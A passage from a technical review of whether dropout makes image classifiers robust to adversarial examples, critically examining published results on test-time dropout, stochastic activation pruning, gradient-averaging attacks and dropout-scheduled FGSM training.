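$$\frac{q}{2(1-q)} \sum_j h_j^2\, \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j^2}.$$

(Wei and colleagues print the factor as $q/(q-1)$, which would make it negative, but the variance of their noise gives $q/(1-q)$.)

To turn this into a penalty on first derivatives, they write

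$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j^2} \approx J_j^\top H J_j, \qquad H = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

Here $J_j$ lists how fast each class score changes with unit $j$, and $p$ lists the predicted class probabilities. The penalty leaves out a term for the curvature of the network itself, which in a ReLU network is zero except at the points where a unit switches on or off. The product $J_j^\top H J_j$ is the variance of the entries of $J_j$, weighted by $p$. A unit that raises every score equally is therefore not penalized, while one that raises the scores of some plausible classes and lowers those of others is penalized heavily. With dropout on several layers, the penalties add up.

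Wei and colleagues then trained language models with this penalty in place of dropout. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, a recurrent network reached about 120 without dropout, 73.76 with it, and 84.52 with the penalty alone. The rest of the benefit came from the randomness of the weight updates. When they also added noise to imitate that randomness, the network reached 72.99, slightly better than with dropout. On a much larger text collection, a transformer reached 24.12 with the penalty alone, 23.39 with dropout, and 29.45 with neither.

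These are good reasons to believe that dropout penalises hidden-layer derivatives, and that this explains much of its benefit on clean data. An attacker, however, changes the input, and the gradient with respect to the input has another factor:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}.$$

Dropout on the hidden layer penalises the output's response to hidden unit $h_j$, not the response of $h_j$ to the input. Consider two one-unit networks, both with an outgoing weight of 1. One computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the other computes $\text{ReLU}(100x - 49.9) + 0.4$. At $x = 0.5$ both output 0.5, but the hidden unit equals 0.5 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. The squared terms that dropout penalises are therefore 0.25 and 0.01, so dropout would favour the second network. But if $x$ rises by 0.01, the first network's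 output rises to 0.51 and the second's to 1.5.

Copying a hidden unit has a similar effect. If ten copies replace the unit, each with a tenth of its outgoing weight, the derivative with respect to each copy is a tenth of the original. The copies' total penalty is also a tenth of the original, and the input gradient stays the same.

Input dropout does penalise derivatives with respect to the input, so it is more likely to help. But the penalty on each pixel is proportional to the square of its value, so a black pixel, with the value zero, adds no penalty however sensitive the network is to it. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and an attacker with an L∞ budget can brighten all of it. As in logistic regression, dropout also hardly penalises sensitivity on images that are easy for the network to classify.

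Wei and colleagues mention other work that trains robust classifiers by penalising derivatives directly. This approach is more promising because it can target the input gradient. Even then, a small gradient at the original image guarantees robustness only very close to that image, and PGD can find steeper slopes further away.

### Flatter minima

Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights at which the training loss is low. The minimum is flat if moving the weights a little barely raises the loss. Networks at flat minima are often more accurate on new data, but a network that tolerates small changes to its weights does not necessarily tolerate changes to its inputs.

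Zhang and Xu provide evidence that dropout leads to flatter minima. They moved the weights of trained networks in a random direction, scaled to the size of the weights, and recorded how fast the loss rose. The loss rose more slowly with dropout in all four comparisons, which covered a fully connected network, two convolutional networks and a transformer. Accuracy improved too, from 98.1% to 98.7% on MNIST and from 34.1% to 54.7% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100.

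They also prove a result for a two-layer ReLU network that already fits its training data perfectly. If training continues with the penalty $R_1$, and the penalty can still fall, the following quantity starts to decrease:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ stands for all its weights. For squared error and a perfect fit, this equals the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all weight directions, so a decrease means a flatter minimum.

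The gradient in this formula is taken with respect to the weights, which an attacker can't change. In linear regression, sensitivity to the weights is completely separate from sensitivity to the input. The output is $\sum_j w_j x_j$, so its gradient is $x$ with respect to the weights and $w$ with respect to the input. Every choice of weights is therefore equally flat, whether or not the model is robust.

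In a deep network the two are related, but loosely. Let $W$ be the first layer's weights and $g$ the gradient of the output with respect to the weighted sums $Wx$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $g x^\top$, and the gradient with respect to the input is $W^\top g$, so

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\, \|\nabla_W f\|.$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the most that the first layer can stretch any input. A flat minimum therefore limits the input gradient only if the first-layer weights also stay small. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten doesn't change any output. This rescaling may change the curvature a great deal, but the adversarial perturbations stay the same.

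Zhang and Xu's experiments partly avoid this problem because they scale the random direction to the weights. In a linear model, flatness measured that way depends on the L2 norm of the weights, so it is related to robustness under an L2 budget. It is still a poor guide to robustness under an L∞ budget, because spreading weight over copies makes a model look flatter without limiting an L∞ attacker.

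Their most relevant evidence for robustness to altered inputs comes from a different experiment, in which they trained wide networks to fit a few points on a curve, with a single number as input. Without dropout, the output oscillated much more between the points. A curve with fewer oscillations is less sensitive to small input changes in many places, so dropout improved a property that matters for adversarial attacks. For a simplified ReLU network, they also prove that the dropout penalty can still fall as long as the fitted curve switches between bending up and bending down more often than the data require. The proof covers only one-dimensional inputs, while an attacker on MNIST can choose among directions in 784 dimensions, most of which are not covered by the training examples.

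### Less informative representations

Dropout might also help by limiting how much the hidden layers carry about the input. If a network discards details that don't matter for the answer, an attacker can't use them. Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, develop this idea with a training goal known as the information bottleneck:

$$\min \; H(y \mid z) + \beta\, I(x; z).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the label and $z$ the hidden representation. The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $z$ is known. The second, the mutual information, measures how much information $z$ contains about the input, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that information is penalized. Multiplying hidden units by random noise reduces the second term, and ordinary dropout is the special case where the noise is either zero or a constant.

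Their own method, information dropout, learns how much noise to apply to each unit for each input, so it can add a lot of noise where an image contains clutter and little where it contains the digit. They report that it made networks less sensitive to clutter and to objects that cover part of the image, and that it clearly outperformed ordinary dropout in small networks. Ordinary dropout applies the same rate everywhere, regardless of which details are useful.

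Dropout also encourages redundant copies of hidden units, which weaken its limit on information. Suppose a hidden unit is either +1 or −1 and so carries one bit. At a dropout rate of 0.5, that bit gets through half the time. With four copies of the unit, at least one survives 94% of the time, so nearly all the information gets through.

A representation that carries little information can still be easy to change. A network's choice among ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, yet adversarial perturbations can change it. Sparse representations, in which only a few units are active for each input, have a similar weakness. They give an attacker fewer active units to disturb, but the attacker can also switch on inactive ones, which the dropout penalty ignores because their output is zero. Achille and Soatto did not study attacks, but they cite parallel work that measured the adversarial robustness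 of a similar method.

When dropout is used only in training, its noise also limits information only during training, and each unit passes on its exact value again afterward. The network may have learned to ignore the details that the noise hid, but the information bottleneck doesn't guarantee this.

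## Dropout kept on when the model is used

When dropout is used only in training, the finished network is fixed, so an attacker who computes its gradient on an image gets the same result every time. With test-time dropout, the attacker may know every weight and the dropout rate, but not which units will be off when the network classifies the altered image. Khan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this kind of uncertainty helps the defender. They study networks that draw every weight at random for each prediction, with dropout as a special case. The attacker's gradient is then random too, and a perturbation built from it may fail when the weights are drawn again.

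Keeping dropout on when the model is used defends it more through randomness than through regularisation. Any benefit from regularisation is in the weights and should remain when the dropout masks are off, so attacking the same trained network with the masks on and then off shows which effect is protecting it.

### Defensive dropout

Wang and colleagues present their defence as a game between an attacker and a defender who know each other's strategies. The attacker knows the weights, the layer that has dropout, and the dropout rates in training and at test time. Only the mask of each pass is hidden. The defender sets the rates as follows:

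1. Train the network at a dropout rate between 0.3 and 0.7, choosing the rate that gives the best clean accuracy.
2. Turn on dropout in the same layer at test time, starting from a low rate.
3. Generate adversarial images against the network at that test rate, and measure the attack success rate and the clean accuracy.
4. Raise the test rate and repeat, until clean accuracy has fallen by as much as the defender will accept.

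But only the defender adapts in this game. The attack stays the same, and the stopping rule uses only clean accuracy. A real attacker would change the attack in response to the masks.

The networks had four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with dropout only in the first fully connected layer (200 units for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10). All the attacks were targeted. On MNIST, a dropout rate of 0.3 in training and 0.5 at test time cut the success rate of the C&W attack from 100% to 13.89%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

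The table shows attack success rates on MNIST in per cent. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) repeatedly changes the most influential pixels, with a limit on how many it can change (an L0 budget). The "no dropout" column gives the baseline figures that Wang and colleagues quote, presumably for networks also trained without dropout.

| Attack | Training rate | No dropout | Test rate 0 | Test rate 0.1 | Test rate 0.3 | Test rate 0.5 | Test rate 0.7 |
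|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.7 | 40.67 | 22.74 | 21.89 | 20.67 | 19.56 | 16.44 |
| JSMA | 0.7 | 91.89 | 90.67 | 60.56 | 43.78 | 35.67 | 26.78 |
| C&W | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 24.66 | 24.00 | 13.89 | not given |

Nearly all the benefit against C&W and JSMA comes from the test-time dropout masks. Without them, the C&W attack succeeds every time, even though the network was trained with dropout. Against FGSM, however, about 18 of the 24 points come from training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, training with a dropout rate of 0.5 lowered the FGSM success rate from 32.48% to 15.87%, and adding test-time dropout at a rate of 0.3 lowered it further to 13.89%.

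These FGSM figures measure the effect of dropout used only in training, and the gain looks much larger than the one Sardar and colleagues found. The evidence is still weak, because a targeted attack can miss its target class and still cause an error, and the C&W row shows no sign that the weights themselves became robust.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared their defensive dropout with stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which Dhillon and colleagues proposed. SAP also switches off random units when the model is in use, but it tends to keep those with large outputs. At similar clean accuracy (77% and 76.39%), the C&W attack succeeded 43.33% of the time against defensive dropout and 77.78% of the time against SAP. Successful attacks also made larger changes to the images against defensive dropout, with an average L2 size of about 1.1, compared with 0.618 against SAP.

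The C&W success rates on CIFAR-10 are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that each was calculated from about 90 attacks. Even with so few attacks, a gap of 34 points is too large to be chance. But Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of SAP, and their description omits a step that turned out to be very important.

### Gradient variance

They attribute the difference to the variance of the gradients. They took one CIFAR-10 image, drew 50 gradients under different masks, and plotted the values for 5 of the image's 3,072 inputs. The distributions widened as the test-time dropout rate rose, while those for SAP were much narrower. When the distribution is wide, any single gradient is unreliable, so the attacker's optimisation moves erratically.

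This account is plausible, but variance is the easiest kind of obstacle to remove. The attacker can draw $k$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_k$ at each step and use the average gradient

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f_{M_i}(x), y\big),$$

where $f_{M_i}$ is the subnetwork that mask $M_i$ leaves. The variance of $\hat{g}$ is $1/k$ of the variance of a single gradient. This is a form of expectation over transformation, or EOT.

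For example, suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed over all masks, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A single mask gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging over 10 masks raises this to 74%, and over 100 masks to 98%. If the standard deviation doubled, the attacker would need four times as many masks for the same accuracy, which would slow the attack but not stop it.

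Wang and colleagues don't describe any averaging of this kind. An attack with one mask per step can still make progress, because its errors partly cancel over many steps. In the same example, 100 steps of equal size would move the pixel in the right direction overall about 95% of the time. But such an attack needs many steps, and Wang and colleagues ran only 10 rounds of 100, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used 20 rounds of 10,000. So the 13.89% may be due as much to the attack stopping too early as to the network being robust.

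### How stochastic activation pruning fell

The most instructive test of averaging involves SAP. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, its name for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

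In a layer of $m$ units with outputs $h_1, \dots, h_m$, SAP makes $r$ random draws with replacement. Each draw picks unit $j$ with probability $\pi_j = |h_j| / \sum_i |h_i|$. A unit survives if at least one draw picks it, which has probability

$$s_j = 1 - (1-\pi_j)^r.$$

SAP divides each surviving output by $s_j$ to keep its average value unchanged, as dropout does. With the recommended $r = m$ and a wide layer, an output of average magnitude survives 63% of the time, one three times as large survives 95%, and one a tenth as large survives about 10%. Dhillon and colleagues added SAP to a network after training, so the weights had not adapted to it.

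When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. For two years, this seemed to show clearly that averaging gradients defeats random dropping.

*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reports that the attack targeted an incorrect re-implementation of SAP. The original method averages its outputs over many passes, but the re-implementation used a single pass. Carlini then set $r$ to $2m$ to bring clean accuracy back to about 83%. At that setting, a unit of average size survives 86% of the time, which removes much of the randomness.

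The original attack was run against the correct version of SAP, with outputs averaged over 100 passes. Its targeted success rate stayed below 50% at a budget of 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps. But adversarial images made for the plain network, without SAP, succeeded 70% of the time. An attack that uses less information about the defended network should not do better, so Dhillon and Carlini took this as a sign of gradient masking.

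They then combined the two networks in an attack that, at each step, ran the image forward through the network with SAP but computed the gradient as if no unit had been dropped. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The method is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which an attacker replaces a part of the network that is hard to differentiate with a smoother one, but only when computing the gradient. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often makes attacks less effective, because the gradient it produces is not exactly that of the network under attack.

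The episode shows that averaging a handful of gradients doesn't always work, and that a published break can rest on a mistake. But an attack that takes less computation than averaging still broke the correct version of SAP, and the same attack can be used against defensive dropout. The attacker turns the masks off and takes gradients from the complete network, which approximates the average over subnetworks in a single pass. Wang and colleagues' own C&W attack succeeded 100% of the time on that complete network, but they don't report how often those images also fool the network with its masks on.

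Averaging may even work better on dropout than on SAP. SAP can divide a surviving unit's activation by a tiny probability, which caused exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had to deal with. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 at most doubles the activation.

Averaging did work on another random defence in the same study, which randomly resized each image and padded its edges before classifying it. Its designers had said it was computationally impossible to attack the whole range of resizings. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random samples instead, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

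### Perturbations that barely work

There is a second reason to doubt the C&W figures, apart from noisy gradients. The C&W attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so it tends to stop just past the boundary between two classes, and any disturbance afterwards may push the image back across it.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with noise added to the input. They tuned the PGD and C&W attacks to find small changes to images that reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to 0%. Disturbing the attacked images before classification restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Random noise and deterministic compression did about equally well, and only the size of the disturbance mattered much. They also found that the network's output changes more steeply around these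 adversarial images than around natural ones, which explains why disturbing them so easily restores the correct classification.

So a network can appear to resist C&W without hiding anything from the attacker, who only has to push the image further into the wrong class. Dziedzic and Krishnan showed that this doesn't require knowing the exact defence, by building attacks against Laplace noise and using them on other kinds of noise. After one round of adaptation, accuracy was 46.7% under the noise the attacker had assumed and 23.8% under Gaussian noise, compared with over 90% for both without an attack. With no limit on the number of rounds, accuracy fell to zero.

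This fits the MNIST table above. At a test rate of 0.1, only about 20 of the 200 units in one layer are off, but C&W success drops from 100% to 24.66%. The attack probably found changes that only just worked under the masks sampled during the attack, since it would be surprising if so little randomness had fixed three quarters of the network's weaknesses. The C&W attack has a setting for the margin by which the target class must win, but Wang and colleagues don't state what margin they used.

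Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that random perturbations give almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the network is also trained with noise. Their best case was RobustNet, which adds noise before every convolutional layer during both training and use. An attack that averaged over ten noise samples per step lowered RobustNet's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further samples had less and less effect.

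Defensive dropout also trains with its masks, which is an advantage over SAP. But it applies them in only one layer, and Dziedzic and Krishnan found noise in a single layer ineffective. Their experiments added noise instead of deleting units, so they are only a rough guide to dropout.

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive test of defensive dropout. Such a test would average gradients over many masks, also try the mask-free gradient, require a comfortable margin, and count successes over fresh masks. Restarting the attack from many random points would not be enough. *Adaptive attacks* on other random defences have had this problem, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that restarts are typically insufficient unless every gradient step accounts for the randomness.

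The same weakness still appears in newer work. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that BaRT, a defence that applies random transformations to images, fell below 10% accuracy on two networks under adaptive PGD and AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The paper's own defence kept over 50% on both, but its designers ran the attacks, which is a weaker test than an attack by someone trying to break it.

### Accumulating evidence over masks

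Heavy dropout at test time makes single predictions unreliable, so a natural remedy is to run several masks and combine the answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DDDM*, do this with a drift-diffusion model, which neuroscientists use to describe how people and animals decide on noisy evidence. Evidence arrives bit by bit and accumulates until it reaches a threshold. In their version for MNIST, each pass with a new mask supplies one piece of evidence:

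1. Run the image through the network with a fresh mask and note the three most probable digits in order, say 4, 3, 5.
2. Look up how often that order occurred on training images of each digit.
3. Update the probability of each digit with Bayes' rule.
4. Stop when one digit reaches a probability of 99%, or choose the leading digit after 25 passes.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST in per cent, with a dropout rate of 0.2 in training and 0.6 in testing. The L∞ budget for FGSM, PGD and Square Attack is 0.3.

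| Test | No dropout | One mask | Accumulated over masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.10 | 85.90 | 98.20 |
| FGSM | 12.10 | 49.70 | 71.09 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 36.40 | 51.68 |
| C&W (L2) | 1.70 | 85.40 | 97.94 |
| Square Attack | 19.50 | 64.10 | 87.15 |

Accumulation clearly solves the problem of clean accuracy, but it is harder to tell whether the network resists attacks. PGD and C&W both defeat the plain network. With accumulated masks, PGD still causes errors on nearly half the images, but C&W does so on only 2%. PGD can change an image by as much as its limit allows, while C&W searches for the smallest change that works, so this pattern would be expected if the masks mainly undo changes that are barely large enough to cause an error.

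Chen and colleagues also report higher figures, such as 74.85% under PGD, by picking the best pair of rates for each attack. A defender has to choose the rates before knowing the attack, so the figures in the table are fairer. The choice matters even more on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 5.24% without dropout, 36.76% with one pair of rates for all attacks, and 68.46% with the best pair for PGD. Accumulation improved on a single mask by less than a percentage point on this dataset, which Chen and colleagues attribute to too little randomness in a large network.

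They also tested a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under an attack that edits the text, its accuracy was 1.7% without dropout, 22.1% with one mask, and 86.75% with accumulation. Voting can't explain the rise from 22.1% to 86.75%. With two classes, a vote can be right only if at least half the masks give the right answer, and if 22.1% of single predictions are right, that can be true of at most 44.2% of the reviews. The two figures probably come from different sets of attacked reviews.

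Chen and colleagues contrast their method with defences that obscure gradients and so remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. But the random masks in their own method also obscure gradients, and Chen and colleagues describe no attack that averages over masks.

Averaging more passes, each with its own mask, also makes the result less random, and with enough passes the system gives the same answer every time. It is then a deterministic classifier that takes more computation to run than an ordinary one. An attacker no longer has to guess the masks and only needs to find a good gradient for their average.

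### Dropping pixels

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, apply random masks to the image instead of the hidden units, both in training and at test time, and average gradients in their attack. Each mask deletes up to 90% of the individual colour values, which is possible because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so alike. A 110-layer network scored 93.9% on intact CIFAR-10 images. A network of the same design, trained with a new deletion rate between 0 and 1 for each image, still scored 83.0% with 90% of the values missing.

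The attack was PGD, with the gradient averaged over ten dropout masks at every step. On CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, higher dropout rates gave higher accuracy against L0, L2 and L∞ attacks, but somewhat lower clean accuracy. This is better evidence than an attack with a single mask would give, and the perturbation limits were not small (16/255 under L∞ on CIFAR-10, twice the usual limit).

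Ten masks are too few at such rates, though. At 90%, the chance that a given colour value is missing from all ten masks is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. At each step, the attack therefore has no information about roughly a third of the image, and for another 39% it relies on a single mask. With 100 masks, the share missing from every mask would be about 0.003%. Fresh masks at later steps fill some of the gaps, but a stronger attack would probably have found more errors. Dropping pixels also doesn't reduce the proportion of values that are altered. If an attacker changes 3% of the values, about 3% of the surviving values are altered too, whatever the dropout rate, although the attacker can't choose which ones survive.

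*An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (Goel, 2020) applies dropout to hidden units and recommends test-time dropout as a defence for phones and watches that needs little compute. On MNIST, a network with dropout rates of 45%, 3% and 7.5% on three of its layers kept 79% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, compared with 23% for a baseline network. Under PGD, it kept 62.5%, compared with 20% for the baseline. On clean images, its accuracy was 96% and the baseline's was 98%.

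These gains are large, but there are several reasons to doubt them. Goel chose the dropout rates partly by their accuracy on attacked images, and doesn't state how the attack handled the masks or whether it used the defended network's gradients. The baseline also had a dropout layer, presumably active only in training. The PGD attack seems weak, since it left the baseline with 20% accuracy at budgets of up to 0.3, whereas Chen and colleagues reduced an undefended network to 0%. Adversarial training reached only 61% under FGSM at 0.1 in Goel's review, although Goodfellow and colleagues had reached 82% at 0.25. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how these defences would rank under a careful attack.

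### When randomness can help

None of this proves that randomness is useless. In principle, it can protect a model even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as the attacker has to commit to a perturbation before the mask is drawn. For an image $x$ with label $y$,

$$\max_\delta \; \Pr_M\big[f_M(x+\delta) \neq y\big] \;\le\; \Pr_M\big[\text{some allowed } \delta \text{ fools } f_M\big].$$

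The left side is the success rate of the best single perturbation against a random mask $M$, and the right side is the success rate of an attacker who sees the mask before choosing a perturbation. Randomness helps to the extent that the left side is smaller than the right.

In a simple case, dropout picks one of two subnetworks with equal probability, and each can be fooled by a perturbation that doesn't fool the other. If no perturbation fools both, an attacker always succeeds against either subnetwork alone but only half the time against a random choice between them. Averaging gradients over the subnetworks doesn't raise that rate, because there is no better perturbation to find. If some perturbation does fool both, the attacker can use it every time, and choosing at random gives no protection.

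Dropout's subnetworks look more like the second case, since they share their weights and even separately trained networks often fall to the same perturbation.

For input dropout on a linear model, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the attacker gains nothing from seeing the mask. With the mask applied, the score is $\sum_j r_j w_j x_j/(1-q)$, where each $r_j$ is 0 or 1. If the right answer needs a high score, the worst change to input $j$ under an L∞ budget is $-\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w_j)$. A mask can cancel the effect of that change or scale it up, but it can't reverse its sign, so the same perturbation is the worst one for every mask.

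In a deep network, the best perturbation can differ from mask to mask, because lowering one hidden unit may mean raising another. Randomness may therefore help, by an amount that depends on how much the perturbations that fool one subnetwork differ from those that fool another. Gradient variance doesn't measure this, because gradients can vary a great deal between masks while a single perturbation still fools nearly all the subnetworks.

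Randomness hinders attackers more when they can only query the model. These attackers often estimate a gradient by dividing the difference between the outputs at two nearby inputs by the distance between the inputs. If the inputs are 0.02 apart and each output carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error of the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Reducing that to 0.01 takes about 5,000 pairs of queries for one direction.

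*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) tests a similar defence that adds noise to the output instead of using dropout. A white-box attacker overcame it by averaging a few samples. An attacker limited to queries did much worse than against an undefended model, even when it averaged over the noise and used twice as many steps. Dziedzic and Krishnan similarly found that an attack that follows the boundary between classes failed against RobustNet because the boundary kept moving. Chen and colleagues' result for Square Attack, which also works by queries, may have the same cause.

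That helps when an attacker must pay for each query to the model. It helps less against an attacker who can train a similar network and transfer perturbations from it. Adversarial images made on the plain network fooled SAP 70% of the time, although in that test the attacker had the defended network's own weights.

### Disagreement between masks as a warning

Random masks could also help detect attacks instead of resisting them. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with different masks and treats the spread of its answers as a measure of uncertainty. If adversarial images sit close to a decision boundary, the answers should vary more for them than for natural images, and the system could refuse to answer when the spread is large.

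Hosseini and colleagues added a rule of this kind to their pixel dropping. They averaged the class probabilities over ten masks and rejected the image if the average had high entropy, meaning the probability was spread over many classes. They set the threshold so that clean accuracy was 1% lower than with a single pass. Accuracy on attacked images then came close to accuracy on clean ones under the L0 budget and at high dropout rates.

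But their attack targeted only the classifier and had no term to keep the entropy low, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work against an attacker trying to evade it. Such an attacker would look for a perturbation that leads to similar predictions under different dropout masks.

To see how much that matters, suppose a detector runs 20 random masks and raises an alarm unless all of them give the same class. An adversarial image that is given the same wrong class under 60% of masks has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. One that is given the same wrong class under 99.9% of masks gets through 98% of the time. An attacker can raise this percentage by moving the image further into the wrong class, if the perturbation budget allows, which is also how to defeat the random masks themselves.

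Attackers have also found images that consistently fool other random defences. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resizes images, they counted an attack as successful only if the network gave their chosen wrong class on all ten random draws, and every attack succeeded. A detector that looks for disagreement between draws would have caught very few of these images. Under the same ten-draw rule, accuracy with SAP was below 10% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, though this was the faulty version with too little randomness. Athalye and colleagues also report that a detector based on the distances between an input and its neighbours missed adversarial images that the network classified with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

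False alarms also limit the method. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST test, a network with a single dropout mask at a rate of 0.6 misclassified 14% of clean images, so at that rate a detector's predictions would often differ between masks even on clean images. A lower rate would cause fewer false alarms, but the predictions would also differ less often on adversarial images.

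## Dropout as part of adversarial training

Dropout may be useful even if it gives a network no robustness of its own. On this view, adversarial training makes the network robust, and dropout prevents two problems with that training. Training on a one-step attack such as FGSM can produce a network that resists FGSM but is highly vulnerable to PGD. Training on PGD avoids this, but robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Dropout clearly helps with the one-step problem, but the evidence on the late decline is more mixed.

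### How single-step training fails

People train on FGSM because it is fast. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) notes that the computation needed to train on a multi-step attack grows linearly with the number of steps. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu found that one epoch of training on CIFAR-10 took 104 seconds with no attack, 159 with FGSM and 820 with PGD.

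Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 94.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 98.54% of FGSM images, but only 0.09% of PGD images. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the network probably did better on FGSM images than on clean ones because it had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

A network trained on FGSM images can lower its training loss through gradient masking, which makes FGSM fail but leaves the network vulnerable to other attacks. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1, rises to 3 halfway along the FGSM direction, and falls to 0.05 at the full budget. FGSM moves to the full budget in one step and produces a harmless image. Training on that image does nothing to flatten the peak. PGD moves in small steps, so it can still stop near the peak.

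*Fast is better than free* (2020) calls the failure catastrophic overfitting and reports that PGD accuracy suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images, where ordinary overfitting doesn't reduce accuracy. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weak attack and reports it at around epoch 13 on CIFAR-10. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports it at around epoch 30, and at around epoch 180 for a variant called FAST-FGSM.

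So it isn't obvious that dropout, a remedy for ordinary overfitting, should help.

### The dropout schedule

Vivek and Babu tracked the failure with a simple ratio:

$$R_\epsilon = \frac{\text{loss on attacked images}}{\text{loss on the same images, unaltered}}.$$

A working attack keeps the ratio above 1. During FGSM training of a small convolutional network on MNIST, the ratio rose, then fell quickly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 iterations. During PGD training, it rose and levelled off.

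Vivek and Babu also used a separate, normally trained network to make a fixed set of FGSM validation images, so that the network in training could not influence them. The loss on these images started to rise just as the ratio started to fall. They concluded that the network overfits to FGSM images early in training, and that this overfitting disables the attack.

Adding dropout only after the fully connected layers, as is usual, did not fix this. Dropout was therefore added after every non-linear layer, with channel dropout after convolutional layers and ordinary dropout after fully connected layers. With dropout held at a constant rate, raising that rate to as much as 0.4 improved PGD accuracy on MNIST, but higher rates reduced both PGD and clean accuracy.

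The best constant rate depends on the network and is hard to find, so they start high and lower the rate in a straight line:

$$q(t) = \max\Big(0,\; q_0\Big(1 - \frac{t}{rT}\Big)\Big).$$

Here $q_0$ is the starting dropout rate, $t$ the current iteration, $T$ the total number of iterations, and $r$ the fraction of training after which the dropout rate is zero. The CIFAR-10 experiment used $q_0 = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$ over 100 epochs, so the rate was 0.25 after 25 epochs and zero for the last 50. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the rate started at 0.8 and reached zero halfway and three quarters of the way through training, respectively. At every iteration, the procedure generates FGSM images with the current network, trains only on those images, and lowers the rate slightly. The trained network runs without dropout.

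The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD. TRADES, another multi-step method, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Images | L∞ budget | FGSM training | FGSM training with schedule | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.17 | 88.51 | 92.08 | 95.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 16.65 | 69.51 | 75.18 | 78.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.09 | 45.66 | 47.23 | 50.03 |

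On CIFAR-10, the scheduled network comes within two points of PGD training in robust accuracy and takes 187 seconds per epoch instead of 820. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 82.01% compared with 85.70% for PGD training.

The improvement doesn't look like gradient masking. More PGD steps did little further damage, accuracy fell to zero under large perturbations, and transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 were much weaker than white-box ones, leaving accuracy at about 78% rather than 46%. With FGSM training but no schedule, transfer attacks were the stronger ones on MNIST, where the network scored 89% on its own FGSM images but only 72% to 79% on FGSM images made for other networks. On CIFAR-10, the C&W attack also needed much larger changes with the schedule, with an average L2 size of 0.71, compared with 0.10 without it and 0.88 for PGD training.

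But the table doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because the training images also differed. Vivek and Babu trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images without the dropout schedule, but only on FGSM images with it. Their MNIST test with constant dropout rates is fairer, because it appears to vary only the dropout.

It also isn't clear why the schedule keeps working after dropout ends. During dropout, a bend in the loss that makes FGSM fail on one subnetwork may not make it fail on the next, so bending the loss would help little. But the second half of CIFAR-10 training used no dropout, and the network still didn't collapse. Vivek and Babu point out that the learning rate is high early on, when the network overfits to FGSM most easily, and on MNIST robustness suffered if dropout ended before the halfway point. That may be the whole explanation. However, a run of 100 epochs may also be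 too short to show a late collapse, since FAST-FGSM training in the other experiment didn't collapse until about epoch 180.

### Later remedies and sampled subnetworks

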